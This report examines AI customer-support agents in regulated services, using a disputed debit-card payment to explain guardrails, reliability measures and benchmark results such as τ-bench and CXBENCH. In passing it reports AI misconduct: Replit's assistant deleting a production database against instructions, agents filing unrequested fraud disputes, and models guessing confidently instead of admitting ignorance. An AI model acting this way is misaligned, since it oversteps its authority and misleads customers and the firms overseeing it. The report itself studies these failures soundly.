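# AI agents in customer support for regulated consumer services: the evidence on reliability and guardrails

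## What a support agent does and what would have to be shown

A support agent is an AI system that talks with a firm's customers and can act on their accounts. The firm may run it directly or buy it from a supplier. The agent uses a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, to read what the customer says and write replies. It reaches the firm's records through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as to look up an account, freeze a card or refund a payment. A policy is the set of written rules, made by the firm or by law, for what the agent may do and in what order. Banks, insurers, telecom and energy companies, airlines and health services now give these agents work that only human support staff used to do.

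Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can also take actions. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) describes an agentic system as one that receives a goal, splits it into smaller tasks, calls tools, looks at the results and revises its approach. A chatbot can also do damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites press reports of several failures, including a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. That advice could do harm only if a business owner followed it. In another case the paper cites, an AI assistant from the software company Replit caused damage directly by deleting a production database.

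Customers can also use their own agents, for instance to log in to a bank and pay bills. Large US banks let these outside agents see customer accounts but do not let them move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). A bank did not choose the model behind such an agent, write its instructions or test it, so the bank can infer little about it from evidence about its own agent.

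### One disputed payment, step by step

Suppose a customer in the United States finds a $240 debit card payment to a shop she has never heard of. She phones her bank, and a support agent takes the call.

A support agent has to interpret a customer's first message correctly because Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments from consumer accounts, treats a customer who only asks whether a payment has gone through differently from one who says the payment is wrong. Only the second starts the legal procedure for resolving errors, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explains in *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*. An agent that mistakes a complaint for a question will read out the transaction without filing anything.

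The agent then has to establish who is calling. It asks for identifying details, and a tool call compares them with the bank's records. If this check gives the wrong result, the agent either lets a stranger into the account or turns the real customer away. Once the caller's identity is confirmed, the agent looks for the payment in the account. There may be two payments of about the same size that week. If the agent disputes the wrong one, the unknown shop keeps the customer's money and a legitimate merchant faces a complaint.

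The agent then has to apply the policy. Regulation E gives the customer 60 days to dispute the payment, starting when the bank sends the first statement that shows it. An agent that miscounts may tell her she is too late, and she may believe it. It may also persuade her to drop the dispute. If she withdraws it voluntarily, the bank's duties under the procedure end, although she can raise it again within the original 60 days.

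If the agent gets this far without error, it drafts the dispute, stating the transaction, merchant, amount and reason. The dispute should go into the bank's system only after the customer has heard these details and confirmed them. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for agents in regulated customer service, builds this order into the software around the agent. In the default set-up, the agent has no tool for filing. The software files the draft once the customer has confirmed it, and only if the details match. An agent with a filing tool could use it too early, or file something other than what the customer agreed to.

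The last step is the easiest to miss. If the bank also wants her complaint in writing, the agent must by law tell her so during the call and give her the address. Yu and colleagues open with two agents that differ only in whether they give this notice. Both file the same dispute, and the bank's dispute records are identical.

For the customer the difference can be large. A bank that cannot finish its investigation within ten business days must normally credit the disputed amount while it goes on looking. Regulation E lifts that duty if the bank required written confirmation and did not receive it in time. A customer who never heard about the letter will not send one. For a debit card purchase the investigation can run to 90 days, so she could be without her $240 for three months because of one missing sentence. (Whether the bank could lawfully rely on the exception after its own agent failed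 to mention the letter is a separate question, and she would have to know enough to raise it.)

The customer may also need a person at any point in the call. She may say that her former partner has the card and that she is afraid of him, or she may just ask for a person. If the agent doesn't recognize that she needs one, or has nobody to transfer her to, she is kept in a conversation that cannot help her.

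The terms "outcome" and "process" distinguish these failures. The outcome is the final result, such as whether the right dispute is on file. The process is the set of steps required to get there. A run that reaches the right outcome but breaks a required step is a false-pass, which can be detected only from the trace, the ordered record of the conversation's messages, tool calls, results and confirmations.

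### Why mistakes cost more in a regulated service

A service is regulated when the law prescribes how the firm must treat its customers, beyond what their contract says, and a public authority can check compliance and punish violations. The law can also set deadlines. Under Regulation E, a bank has ten business days from the customer's notice to decide whether an error occurred. It must correct an error within one business day of finding it and report the result within three business days of finishing its investigation. The ten days start when the customer complains, so if an AI agent takes the complaint but doesn't file it, the deadline gets closer without anyone at the bank knowing.

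An agent's mistakes can do more harm in some sectors than in others. Yu and colleagues wrote tasks for banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, and in most of these a customer cannot easily switch providers while the firm fixes its mistake. Wrong advice about returning a sweater loses a customer the price of the sweater, but wrong advice about an electricity payment plan can lead to disconnection for people who can least afford it. An agent that misunderstands a rule can also misinform every customer who asks about it, while a human worker would misinform only the callers on one shift. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), holds firms responsible for an agent as they are for an employee, and urges them to fix faults especially quickly where an agent deals with large numbers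 of people or with vulnerable customers.

The older arrangement also produces errors. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, in *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, a Federal Reserve publication for bank compliance staff, describes violations that examiners commonly find in dispute handling, including missing temporary credits and claims that the bank never reasonably investigated. The fair comparison for a support agent is the error rate of the people and systems it replaces, and a firm that has never measured that rate cannot tell whether its agent is an improvement.

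### Three guardrails

A guardrail is any control outside the model's judgment that limits, redirects or records what the agent does. An instruction to the agent does not qualify, because compliance depends on the model. For example, Replit's assistant deleted a database despite instructions forbidding it.

Limits on authority specify which tool calls the agent may make, up to what amount and under what conditions. A bank might let its agent freeze a card immediately and refund a fee of up to $50, but never let it change a customer's address.

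Escalation passes the conversation to a human worker. The agent may start it, or a fixed rule may require it, for example whenever a customer asks for a person or mentions a threat.

Logging keeps the trace, and without it the bank could not find out afterwards which customers were never told about the letter. Logging does not prevent errors during the call.

### How far firms have gone

The best recent figures are for finance. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, working with the Bank for International Settlements, the International Monetary Fund and others, surveyed 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms. Of the financial firms, 73% were at least piloting AI in customer support, and 27% had fully deployed it. 52% were at least piloting agentic AI somewhere in the business, and 23% had gone beyond a pilot.

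Neither figure measures the use of support agents specifically, because the customer support figure combines chatbots that only answer with agents that act, and the agentic figure covers every department. The firms also reported on themselves. Young technology-based firms outnumber traditional institutions in the sample and adopt AI faster, with 82% at least piloting it in customer support, compared with 67% of traditional firms. Official statistics lag behind, and the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relies on an adoption figure from 2024 while regulators prepare a new survey.

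These systems also vary in how much they do alone. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, sorts uses of AI into five levels by the human's role. The human uses AI as a tool at the first level, collaborates with it at the second, takes its advice and decides at the third, and approves actions it has prepared at the fourth. At the fifth, the human watches outcomes while the AI acts within agreed limits. Mills found that retail finance firms have so far mostly kept humans in the loop, though they are already piloting and rolling out more autonomous uses.

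Recent launches at two large North American banks fit that description. In November 2026 the Canadian bank BMO announced an agent for problems with credit card transactions, a task close to the one in the example above. PYMNTS's *BMO Turns to Agentic AI to Resolve Card Issues* (2026) describes it as a tool for employees. At Bank of America, more than 18,000 customer service staff use an assistant that summarises why a client is calling and suggests next steps (Bacudo, 2026, *Bank of America adds AI to EricaAssist for faster calls*). The bank says that calls are now nearly a minute shorter. The shorter calls are weak evidence about an agent working alone, because a human worker receives each of the assistant's suggestions first and can ignore a bad one.

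### The claims and the evidence for them

Rabanser and colleagues borrow their account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. They divide it into consistency (the same task gets the same result each time), robustness (small changes in wording or a slow database do not disrupt the agent's work), predictability (the agent's confidence matches how often it succeeds) and safety (failures stay within tolerable limits). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world. For a firm deploying an agent to customers, these qualities amount to six claims.

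Much of the evidence comes from tests in which language models simulate customers and grade the agent's conversations. Each simulated customer has a goal and a set of private facts. A model used for grading, called a large language model (LLM) judge, checks the conversation against a checklist. Judges can assess questions that a fixed rule cannot, such as whether the agent promised too much.

| Claim | In the disputed payment | Evidence that can bear on it |
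|---|---|---|
| Right outcome | The bank's records show a dispute over the correct payment and amount | Repeated tests with simulated customers; operating records that follow the case to its end |
| Required process | The agent gave the notice and obtained confirmation before filing | Traces from tests or live calls, graded by fixed rules, LLM judges and people |
| Bounded harm | The worst mistake is small, and the bank can reverse it | Experiments that vary the agent's authority; reported failures |
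| Timely handover | A human worker takes over while the problem is still easy to fix | Field experiments with real customers and real staff |
| Equal service | A caller with halting English gets the same result as a fluent one | Tests that change only the customer; operating records split by group; surveys |
| Finding and repairing mistakes | The bank identifies the customers who missed the notice and puts things right | Logs, complaint files, outside checks |

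Evidence for one claim about a support agent often doesn't support another. Yu and colleagues ran seven models on 120 tasks each. The agents reached the right outcome in 69% of the runs, but they reached it and followed every required step in only 14%. A firm that checked only the final records would have passed all 69%, including the runs that skipped required steps. The 14% figure depends on which requirements the researchers chose to encode, and it is not a legal finding.

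An agent's average score is a poor guide to whether the harm it can do is bounded. Most failures of agents are benign and a few are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, and a few hundred conversations without a failure provide almost no evidence about an event that happens once in fifty thousand. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does terrible damage in the remaining 1% would still have a high average. A firm can bound harm by limiting the agent's authority. If the agent has no tool for moving more than $50, the firm can cap the loss from any single refund without predicting how the model will behave.

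Handover depends on people as well as on the model. A laboratory test can measure whether an agent recognises a case it can't handle, but not whether a human worker picks up within two minutes, reads the trace, or makes the customer start again.

Many firms are not yet collecting evidence on whether their AI serves customers equally. About two-thirds of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey do not monitor their AI for bias, according to the online summary of the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A high overall success rate can hide a group of customers for whom the agent rarely works, particularly if those customers are few or tend to hang up early.

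Surveys can capture things that traces don't record, such as whether a customer felt heard or gave up and paid the $240 herself. But they can miss mistakes in how the agent handled the case. A customer who never learned that she had to send a letter cannot report that the agent didn't tell her, and she may well give it five stars on the evening of the call.

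## How reliability is measured and how many conversations a claim needs

A success rate is an average over many conversations, so agents that fail in very different ways can have the same rate. Suppose a bank tests its support agent and finds that 95% of disputed payments end with the right dispute on file. The agent might handle most kinds of dispute perfectly and always fail on a few, or it might fail 5% of the time on every kind. In the first case, the bank can send the few bad kinds to human workers. In the second, the bank can't tell from the kind of dispute which ones to send, and two customers with identical disputes may get different answers.

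### Repeating the same task

Testers can tell these agents apart by running each task several times. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced a measure for this called pass^k (read "pass hat k"). It is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate tries, averaged over the tasks, so it falls as k grows. Researchers who test code-writing models already used a similar-looking measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds and so rises with k. Pass@k suits work where someone can generate several answers and keep one that passes a check, but a support customer gets only one conversation.

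For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when failures are spread evenly across tasks. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time on every task, its pass^k for eight tries is 0.95^8, or about 66%. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 90% of the time on the other half, the average is still 95%, but pass^k for eight tries is the mean of 100% and 43%, or about 72%. An agent that always succeeds on 95% of the tasks and never on the rest would score 95% for any k.

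An agent's true success rate on a task is unknown, so testers estimate pass^k from a limited number of tries. If an agent succeeds in c of n tries at a task, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k). Testers then average these estimates over all tasks. C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k tries out of n, and C(c,k) is the number of those picks that contain only successes. With nine successes in ten tries and k = 2, the estimate is 36/45, or 80%.

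The formula with C(c,k) is correct on average. It needs at least k tries per task, and preferably many more, since with exactly k tries each task scores either 0 or 1. Simply raising the observed success rate to the power k overstates reliability, because lucky runs raise the result more than unlucky runs lower it. For an agent with a true success rate of 90%, tested ten times on a task, this method gives 55% on average for k = 8, but the correct value is 43%.

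In Yao and colleagues' original tests, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single try, and its pass^k for eight tries was about 25%. These results are for an old model, but they show how to read the measure. If the agent had had a 61% chance of succeeding on every task, the eight-try figure would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely.

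Pass^k does not measure how many customers are harmed. An agent with a 95% success rate fails five customers in a hundred however the failures are spread across tasks, and for a customer who calls once, the relevant figure is the single-try success rate for her kind of problem. Pass^k also depends on how the tester defines success. Yao and colleagues graded the final database and the information given to the customer, and they point out that an agent could pass after issuing a return the customer never confirmed. If the agent made that mistake in all eight runs of such a test, all eight would still count as successes.

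### How many clean conversations rule out a rare harm

Measuring an ordinary success rate doesn't take much data. If the true rate is near 95%, a firm can measure it to within two percentage points either way with about 450 randomly chosen conversations. To measure it as precisely for a group that makes up 1% of callers, the firm would have to collect about 45,000 conversations to get 450 from that group.

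Rare, serious errors are harder still, because a test may not contain any. Suppose an agent makes some harmful error, such as freezing the wrong customer's account, with probability p in each conversation, and suppose that conversations are independent of each other. The chance of seeing no such error in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. A tester with a clean record can then ask how large p could be before that record would be implausible. By convention, "implausible" means a chance below 5%, so the tester solves

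(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. So after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p, is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

Three hundred conversations without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 1%. Ruling out more than one harmful error in 10,000 conversations takes about 30,000 clean ones. An agent that passed that test could still make 100 harmful errors a month at a firm with a million customer contacts a month. Lowering the bound to one error a month would take three million clean conversations. The agent's true error rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but a test of this size cannot establish that.

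The formula also assumes that the agent makes no harmful errors during the test. If it makes one, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the same claim needs about 47,000 runs with no second error. A firm that fixes the fault has changed the agent, so it should restart the count rather than just delete the failed run.

Each run also needs checking. If a missing step shows up only in the trace, a reviewer has to read the trace, and at five minutes each, 30,000 traces would take 2,500 hours. An LLM judge is much faster, but one that misses half of the harmful errors doubles the bound from 3/n to 6/n.

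### What weakens the calculation

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this definition assumes an agreed meaning of failure, a known mix of demands on the system, and fixed operating conditions, and they argue that AI agents currently have none of these. The rule of three depends on the same assumptions, so 30,000 runs without a failure can be much weaker evidence of reliability than the formula implies.

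One reason is that the test cases may not resemble real calls. Suppose one caller in a thousand is afraid of a former partner who shares the account, and the agent makes a harmful mistake in a tenth of those calls. That alone produces one harmful error in 10,000 conversations. A representative sample of 30,000 calls would include about 30 such callers and, on average, three errors. If the test writers never thought of this situation, their test set would include no such callers, and a clean result would not show that the agent handles them safely, however many times the test was run.

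Failures can also share a cause. A tester might reach 30,000 runs by repeating 300 tasks 100 times each. If the agent misreads a rule, it may fail nearly every time the rule comes up and hardly ever elsewhere, so the repeats add little information. If the task fully determines the result, the tester effectively has 300 observations, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1%. The standard correction for grouped samples divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per task and ρ is the correlation between repeats. With 100 repeats per task, even a modest correlation of 0.1 makes 30,000 runs equivalent to about 2,750 independent runs, and the bound rises to roughly one in 900.

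In live service, errors with a shared cause occur together. A hundred harmful errors a month could mean three or four a day, or all hundred on the morning after a database update.

The third problem is that agents change. The *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared 103 commercially hosted versions of six openly available models with the firm's own reference copies. Of these, 24 scored below the reference by a statistically significant margin, far more than chance would explain. Hosting companies compress models to save money, limit the length of answers, and sometimes introduce bugs. A firm that tests a model at one supplier and runs it at another under the same name could therefore end up with a less accurate agent.

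A new version of a model can be better overall but worse at something the firm depends on. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, gained two points on the general index in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But it scored 14 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on a test of answering questions about software, because it left out key facts more often. The customer in the disputed-payment example lost her temporary credit because of this kind of omission.

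When a firm changes the model, prompt, policy text or a tool, its earlier results are doubtful until it has repeated enough of the test to know that the agent still behaves the same way. Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning tests at regular intervals even when the firm has changed nothing, because the databases and data formats the agent uses change.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

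Pass^k and the rule of three each produce a single number. Rabanser and colleagues built a broader set of measures, with one group for each of their four dimensions. They designed the measures to depend as little as possible on how often the agent succeeds. All scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

| Dimension | What the testers do | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of outcome | Run each task five times and record the share of successes, p | Mean over tasks of (2p − 1)² |
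| Consistency of path | Compare the actions taken in each pair of runs | 1 − average difference, once for the mix of actions and once for their order |
| Consistency of resources | Compare cost and time across runs | exp(−average of standard deviation ÷ mean) |
| Robustness | Inject tool failures, change data formats, or reword the request | Success rate under the change ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
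| Predictability | Ask the agent afterwards how confident it is (c), and record success as y = 1 or failure as y = 0 | 1 − mean of (c − y)² |
| Safety | Have an LLM judge look for broken constraints and grade their severity | 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of violations) |

A task gets full marks under the outcome formula if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and zero if the agent succeeds half the time. An agent that always fails the same tasks and always succeeds at the rest therefore gets a perfect consistency score. Rabanser and colleagues intended this because they think targeted repairs and suitable guardrails are possible when an agent fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not when the set changes each time.

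The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and excludes safety. The group's own results show how an average can hide violations. On Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* results page, as of March 2026, the top agent had a safety score of 0.99 even though it broke a constraint in about 2% of runs. The score is high because the formula multiplies that 2% by an average severity of one half. At a million contacts a month, a 2% rate would mean 20,000 violations a month.

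Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, the airline part of τ-bench and GAIA. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest, such as answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy. The 165 GAIA tasks are general ones that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps.

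Over those two years, accuracy rose quickly, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, the benchmark closer to customer support, and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the more structured customer-service tasks may make consistent behaviour easier. Overall reliability rose slowly partly because the score includes how well models handle tool failures and changed data formats, and most models already handled these so well that they had little room to improve. Lack of room to improve is a less plausible explanation for the slow progress on outcome consistency, because those scores remained low for every model.

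The detailed results matter more to a firm than the overall score. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. That might be harmless for a shopping assistant, but if a bank's agent files a dispute before the customer confirms it, the bank has broken the required process even though the agent took all the right actions. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they know more ways to do a task. Many models handled a failing tool well but still did worse when a request was reworded, as customers often do.

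Accuracy and consistency are only loosely related on the results page. Its outcome scores are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests they come from an earlier version of the formula that counted a task only if all five runs agreed. If so, the top agent, which succeeded in 83.1% of its runs, gave the same result every time on 20 of the 26 tasks. Another agent succeeded in 78.5% of its runs but was consistent on only 13 tasks, while a third succeeded in just 59.2% but was consistent on 17. A firm comparing the first two on accuracy alone would see a gap of less than five points and might pick the cheaper one.

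These are small tests. Twenty-six tasks run five times make 130 runs, so even if an agent committed no violations, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its violation rate at 2.3%, before allowing for violations that share a cause. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one software set-up around the models on each benchmark, and another could produce a different profile.

These measurements would be unnecessary for a model that never fails, since it would automatically be consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but argue that no current model is near perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. The newest models in their study were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but stronger ones have come out since.

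### Newer models: consistency and guessing

Results from November 2026 suggest that the gap has narrowed for the best models but has not closed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Among all 18 models, the difference between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. A firm that picks a small,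 cheap model may therefore get much less consistency than the best models provide.

The test shows that a model can be nearly perfect on a single try and still be inconsistent when the wording or details change slightly, but the 85.8% does not estimate how consistent a support agent would be. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, which makes the exam harder than everyday work. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and phone calls about disputed payments involve little of that. The test also involves no tools or conversation.

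Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a harder test, had similar results. It gave models three tries at each of 161 tasks, which asked questions about scientific images. Many models solved about the same number of tasks at least once, but the top scorers solved more of them repeatedly. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 tasks.

A support agent that sometimes makes mistakes can still be safe to use if it can detect when it is likely to be wrong, because it can then look something up or hand over to a human worker. This requires both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches results, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Discrimination means that confidence is higher for successes than for failures. An agent that reports 83% confidence on every call and succeeds on 83% of them has perfect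 calibration but no discrimination, so a bank cannot use its confidence to decide which calls to hand over.

Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA. On the March 2026 results page, the top agent scored 0.93 for calibration and 0.68 for discrimination. The discrimination score means that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agents rated their confidence only after finishing the task, when a support agent may already have moved the money.

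Guessing is a related weakness, and leading models differ widely in how often they do it. Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many topics and calculates how often a model that cannot answer correctly guesses instead of admitting it does not know. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis measured 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, although only one other model answered more of the questions correctly.

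A more knowledgeable model can give more wrong answers. Carbon answered 58% of the general knowledge questions correctly and Argon 48%. But of the questions they didn't answer correctly, Carbon guessed on 11% and Argon on 4%, which makes about 4.6 and 2.1 wrong answers per hundred questions. For a customer asking whether she still has time to dispute a payment, "I don't know, let me find someone who does" is much better than a confident wrong date. General knowledge questions are only a rough guide to how often a support agent will guess, since it can normally consult the policy text and the customer's account. A firm choosing a model should therefore measure its guessing on the firm's own questions, including some that the policy does not answer.

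### Bounding the harm when the model is inconsistent

All of these measurements assume that the model must be reliable. A limit on authority, such as the $50 cap on refunds, does not depend on the model. To show that the agent won't refund $5,000, the firm needs to show that the software always applies the limit. A fixed rule gives the same result for the same input, so programmers can test this thoroughly with a few cases instead of 30,000 clean conversations.

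Limiting the size of each refund greatly reduces the possible loss. The hundred harmful errors a month that the rule of three could not exclude would cost at most $5,000 if each were a single wrongful $50 refund. But the firm also needs to limit the total refunded per customer and per day, because a faulty update that made the agent grant wrongful $50 refunds in 1% of a million conversations would cost $500,000.

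This reply works for harms that pass through a tool call, but not for what the agent tells people or forgets to tell them. A spending limit can't stop an agent from wrongly telling a customer that her 60 days are over, and measuring errors of that kind still requires the large samples. The firm can prevent some of these errors by not relying on the model. For example, software could play the same notice about written confirmation on every dispute call and record that it did.

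## Tests with simulated customers

Collecting thousands of graded conversations with real customers would be slow, and those customers would suffer from the agent's mistakes. In tests with simulated customers, the firm, its records and its software are invented too.

### How a test runs

One banking task in CXBENCH, the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, begins with a customer complaining that a cash machine gave her $60 but took $100 from her account. The simulated bank has a database containing her account and its transactions. The agent gets written policy instructions and tools for tasks such as reading her records, classifying the error and drafting a dispute. The model playing the customer gets a list of private facts, such as the transaction number and the $40 difference, which the agent can learn only by asking her or looking up the records.

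The customer's first message is fixed. After that, the two models write to each other until the task is over or the conversation reaches a length limit. When the agent calls a tool that changes something, the software updates the database as a real system would. At the end, a program compares the database with the result the designers specified, in this case a dispute over the right transaction with the right details.

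Two conversations can take very different routes to the same result, and the program grades both in the same way at almost no cost. Testers can also reset the database and run the task again. The simulated customer words her replies a little differently each time, so repeated runs show how consistent the agent is, which is what pass^k measures. (How closely she resembles a real caller is a separate question.)

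### From shop returns to a bank's rulebook

Researchers at Sierra, a company that sells AI customer-service agents, developed the best-known tests of this kind, the τ-bench (tau-bench) family. The first version, from 2024, has 165 tasks set in an online shop and an airline. The agent has tools, but the simulated customer can only talk.

In τ²-bench, from June 2025, the customer has tools too. Its new tasks are set at a phone company, where a customer's mobile data or picture messages have stopped working. The agent can look up the account, but it has to talk the customer through some of the fixes because only she can operate her phone. The agent succeeds only if the service works at the end. Many regulated services also depend on steps that only the customer can take. A bank's agent cannot write the customer's letter for her, and an energy company's agent cannot read her meter.

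By spring 2026, the best models could complete almost all the phone tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a page that collects scores, lists 99.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 98.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These scores show that an agent can follow a troubleshooting procedure it is given, but at a real bank it may first have to find the right one.

Sierra's τ³-bench, from March 2026, added voice calls and tasks in which the agent must search a company's documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes an imitation bank, τ-Banking, with 698 linked documents, ranging from product descriptions to internal procedures for replacing a card. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 are mentioned only in the documents, so the agent must find the right procedure before it can carry it out. The average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents.

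In one of the 97 tasks, a customer has lost her wallet and asks the agent to freeze her card. Given her recent transactions, the rules for that card require the agent to cancel it instead, so an agent that does what she asks fails the task. In another, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is open, and many agents handle the requests in the order she made them, so the bank rejects the increase.

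Simulated customers can also be wrong about the facts. In one task, the agent files a dispute, which the bank's system lists as under review. The customer then claims that the bank has approved all her disputes and asks for the money. Many agents credit her account without checking. Shi and colleagues attribute about 4% of failures to this kind of misplaced trust. They attribute about 23% to poor searching and unfounded assumptions, such as recommending credit cards to a customer who asked which account pays the best referral bonus.

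In March 2026, the best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, succeeded in 25.5% of single tries. No agent succeeded in all four tries on more than 13.4% of the tasks.

To test how much of the difficulty lay in finding the documents, Shi and colleagues then gave each agent exactly the documents it needed. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best result, 39.7%, up from 24.7% with its best search method. Agents given the whole rulebook at once did worse than agents that had to search, with a best result of about 12%. A firm can therefore expect some improvement from better search software, but even with the right documents, the best model failed about 60% of the time. The agents had trouble working out how several rules combine in one customer's case.

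Agents with similar scores could also differ greatly in speed. GPT-5.2 took roughly nine times as long per task as Claude Opus 4.5 for about the same success rate. The score does not measure speed, which would matter to a customer waiting on the phone.

### How far newer models have come

Scores on τ-Banking have about doubled since March. By May, GPT-5.5 had completed 37.4% of tasks on a single try and 20.6% on all four tries, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*. Sierra read thousands of conversations and found that stronger agents searched again whenever the customer mentioned something new, such as a medical emergency, while weaker agents searched once at the start and relied on those results. GPT-5.5 made about half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2, and its queries were more precise.

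Stronger agents were also better at stopping once the task was done. Many models completed the task correctly and then did something nobody had asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute after ordering a replacement card. This is risky in a bank, because an unrequested fraud claim can set off an investigation.

The latest results come from Artificial Analysis, which runs the test independently of Sierra. At the start of December 2026, its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. Each model tries each of the 97 tasks five times, for a total of 485 runs, so first and third place are only four successful runs apart, which is far too few to say which of the three models is best.

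None of the top three is from OpenAI or Anthropic, although models from those two companies shared first place on Artificial Analysis' general index in September. A bank that chose its model from a general ranking might therefore not get the one that best follows a bank's rulebook. Artificial Analysis still runs τ-Banking on new models.

Better models explain only part of the rise from 25.5% to 51.3%. Sierra and Artificial Analysis give the agents different search tools. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) also adopted a new version of the tasks and the grading software, which fixed errors in grading agents that had recovered from a setback. Another possible reason is that the tasks are public, so developers can train models on them, deliberately or by accident. In September, Artificial Analysis replaced τ-Banking in its general index with a test whose tasks are private, partly to prevent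 gaming.

The designers steered many conversations towards awkward cases, so the score doesn't estimate how often a bank's agent would fail in everyday service. Many calls to a real bank need only one document and one tool call. Artificial Analysis reports the average over five tries, so the current figures don't measure consistency either. In May, the leading model's score for succeeding on all four tries at a task was a little over half its single-try score. If that ratio still holds, today's best agents would succeed on all four tries in fewer than three tasks in ten.

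### Right outcome, broken process

τ-Banking grades outcomes. An agent that files the correct dispute passes, whatever it told the customer on the way. CXBENCH, which Yu and colleagues published in October 2026, grades the outcome and the process separately.

The researchers took 55 obligations from published regulations and merged the duplicates, which left 53. They wrote a "rule card" for each, linking the legal requirement to something a grader can check in the trace. They then had language models use the cards to write 20 tasks for each of six sectors.

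The cash-machine task tests whether the agent gives the same notice as in the disputed-payment example. Its rule card lists the provision of Regulation E, the conditions under which it applies (the customer complains orally and the bank wants the complaint in writing) and what the customer must be told (that she has to write, and the address). The card also includes a checkpoint that requires the agent to tell her this before asking her to confirm the draft of her dispute.

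An agent that files the right dispute without giving her this information gets a false-pass. Regulation E lets the bank demand confirmation in a separate document that she has to send, but she is unlikely to notice that the agent hasn't told her so. CXBENCH's software has already had her confirm a draft of her complaint during the conversation, which gives her good reason to think the bank needs no further confirmation.

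Fixed rules and an LLM judge both check the process. The rules cover what a program can verify, such as whether the steps came in the right order, whether the agent used only permitted tools, and whether the filed details match those the customer confirmed. The judge covers the rest, using a checklist for each task. The notice about the letter needs a judge because the agent may phrase it in any way. A run passes on process only if it meets every fixed rule and every item on the judge's checklist.

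Each of the seven models attempted each task once, for a total of 840 runs. Of the 582 runs that reached the right outcome, 466 (80%) were false-passes, meaning they broke at least one requirement. The gap between reaching the right outcome and also meeting every requirement differed widely between sectors.

| Sector (140 runs each) | Right outcome | Right outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% |
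| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% |
| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| Telecommunications | 67.1% | 26.4% |
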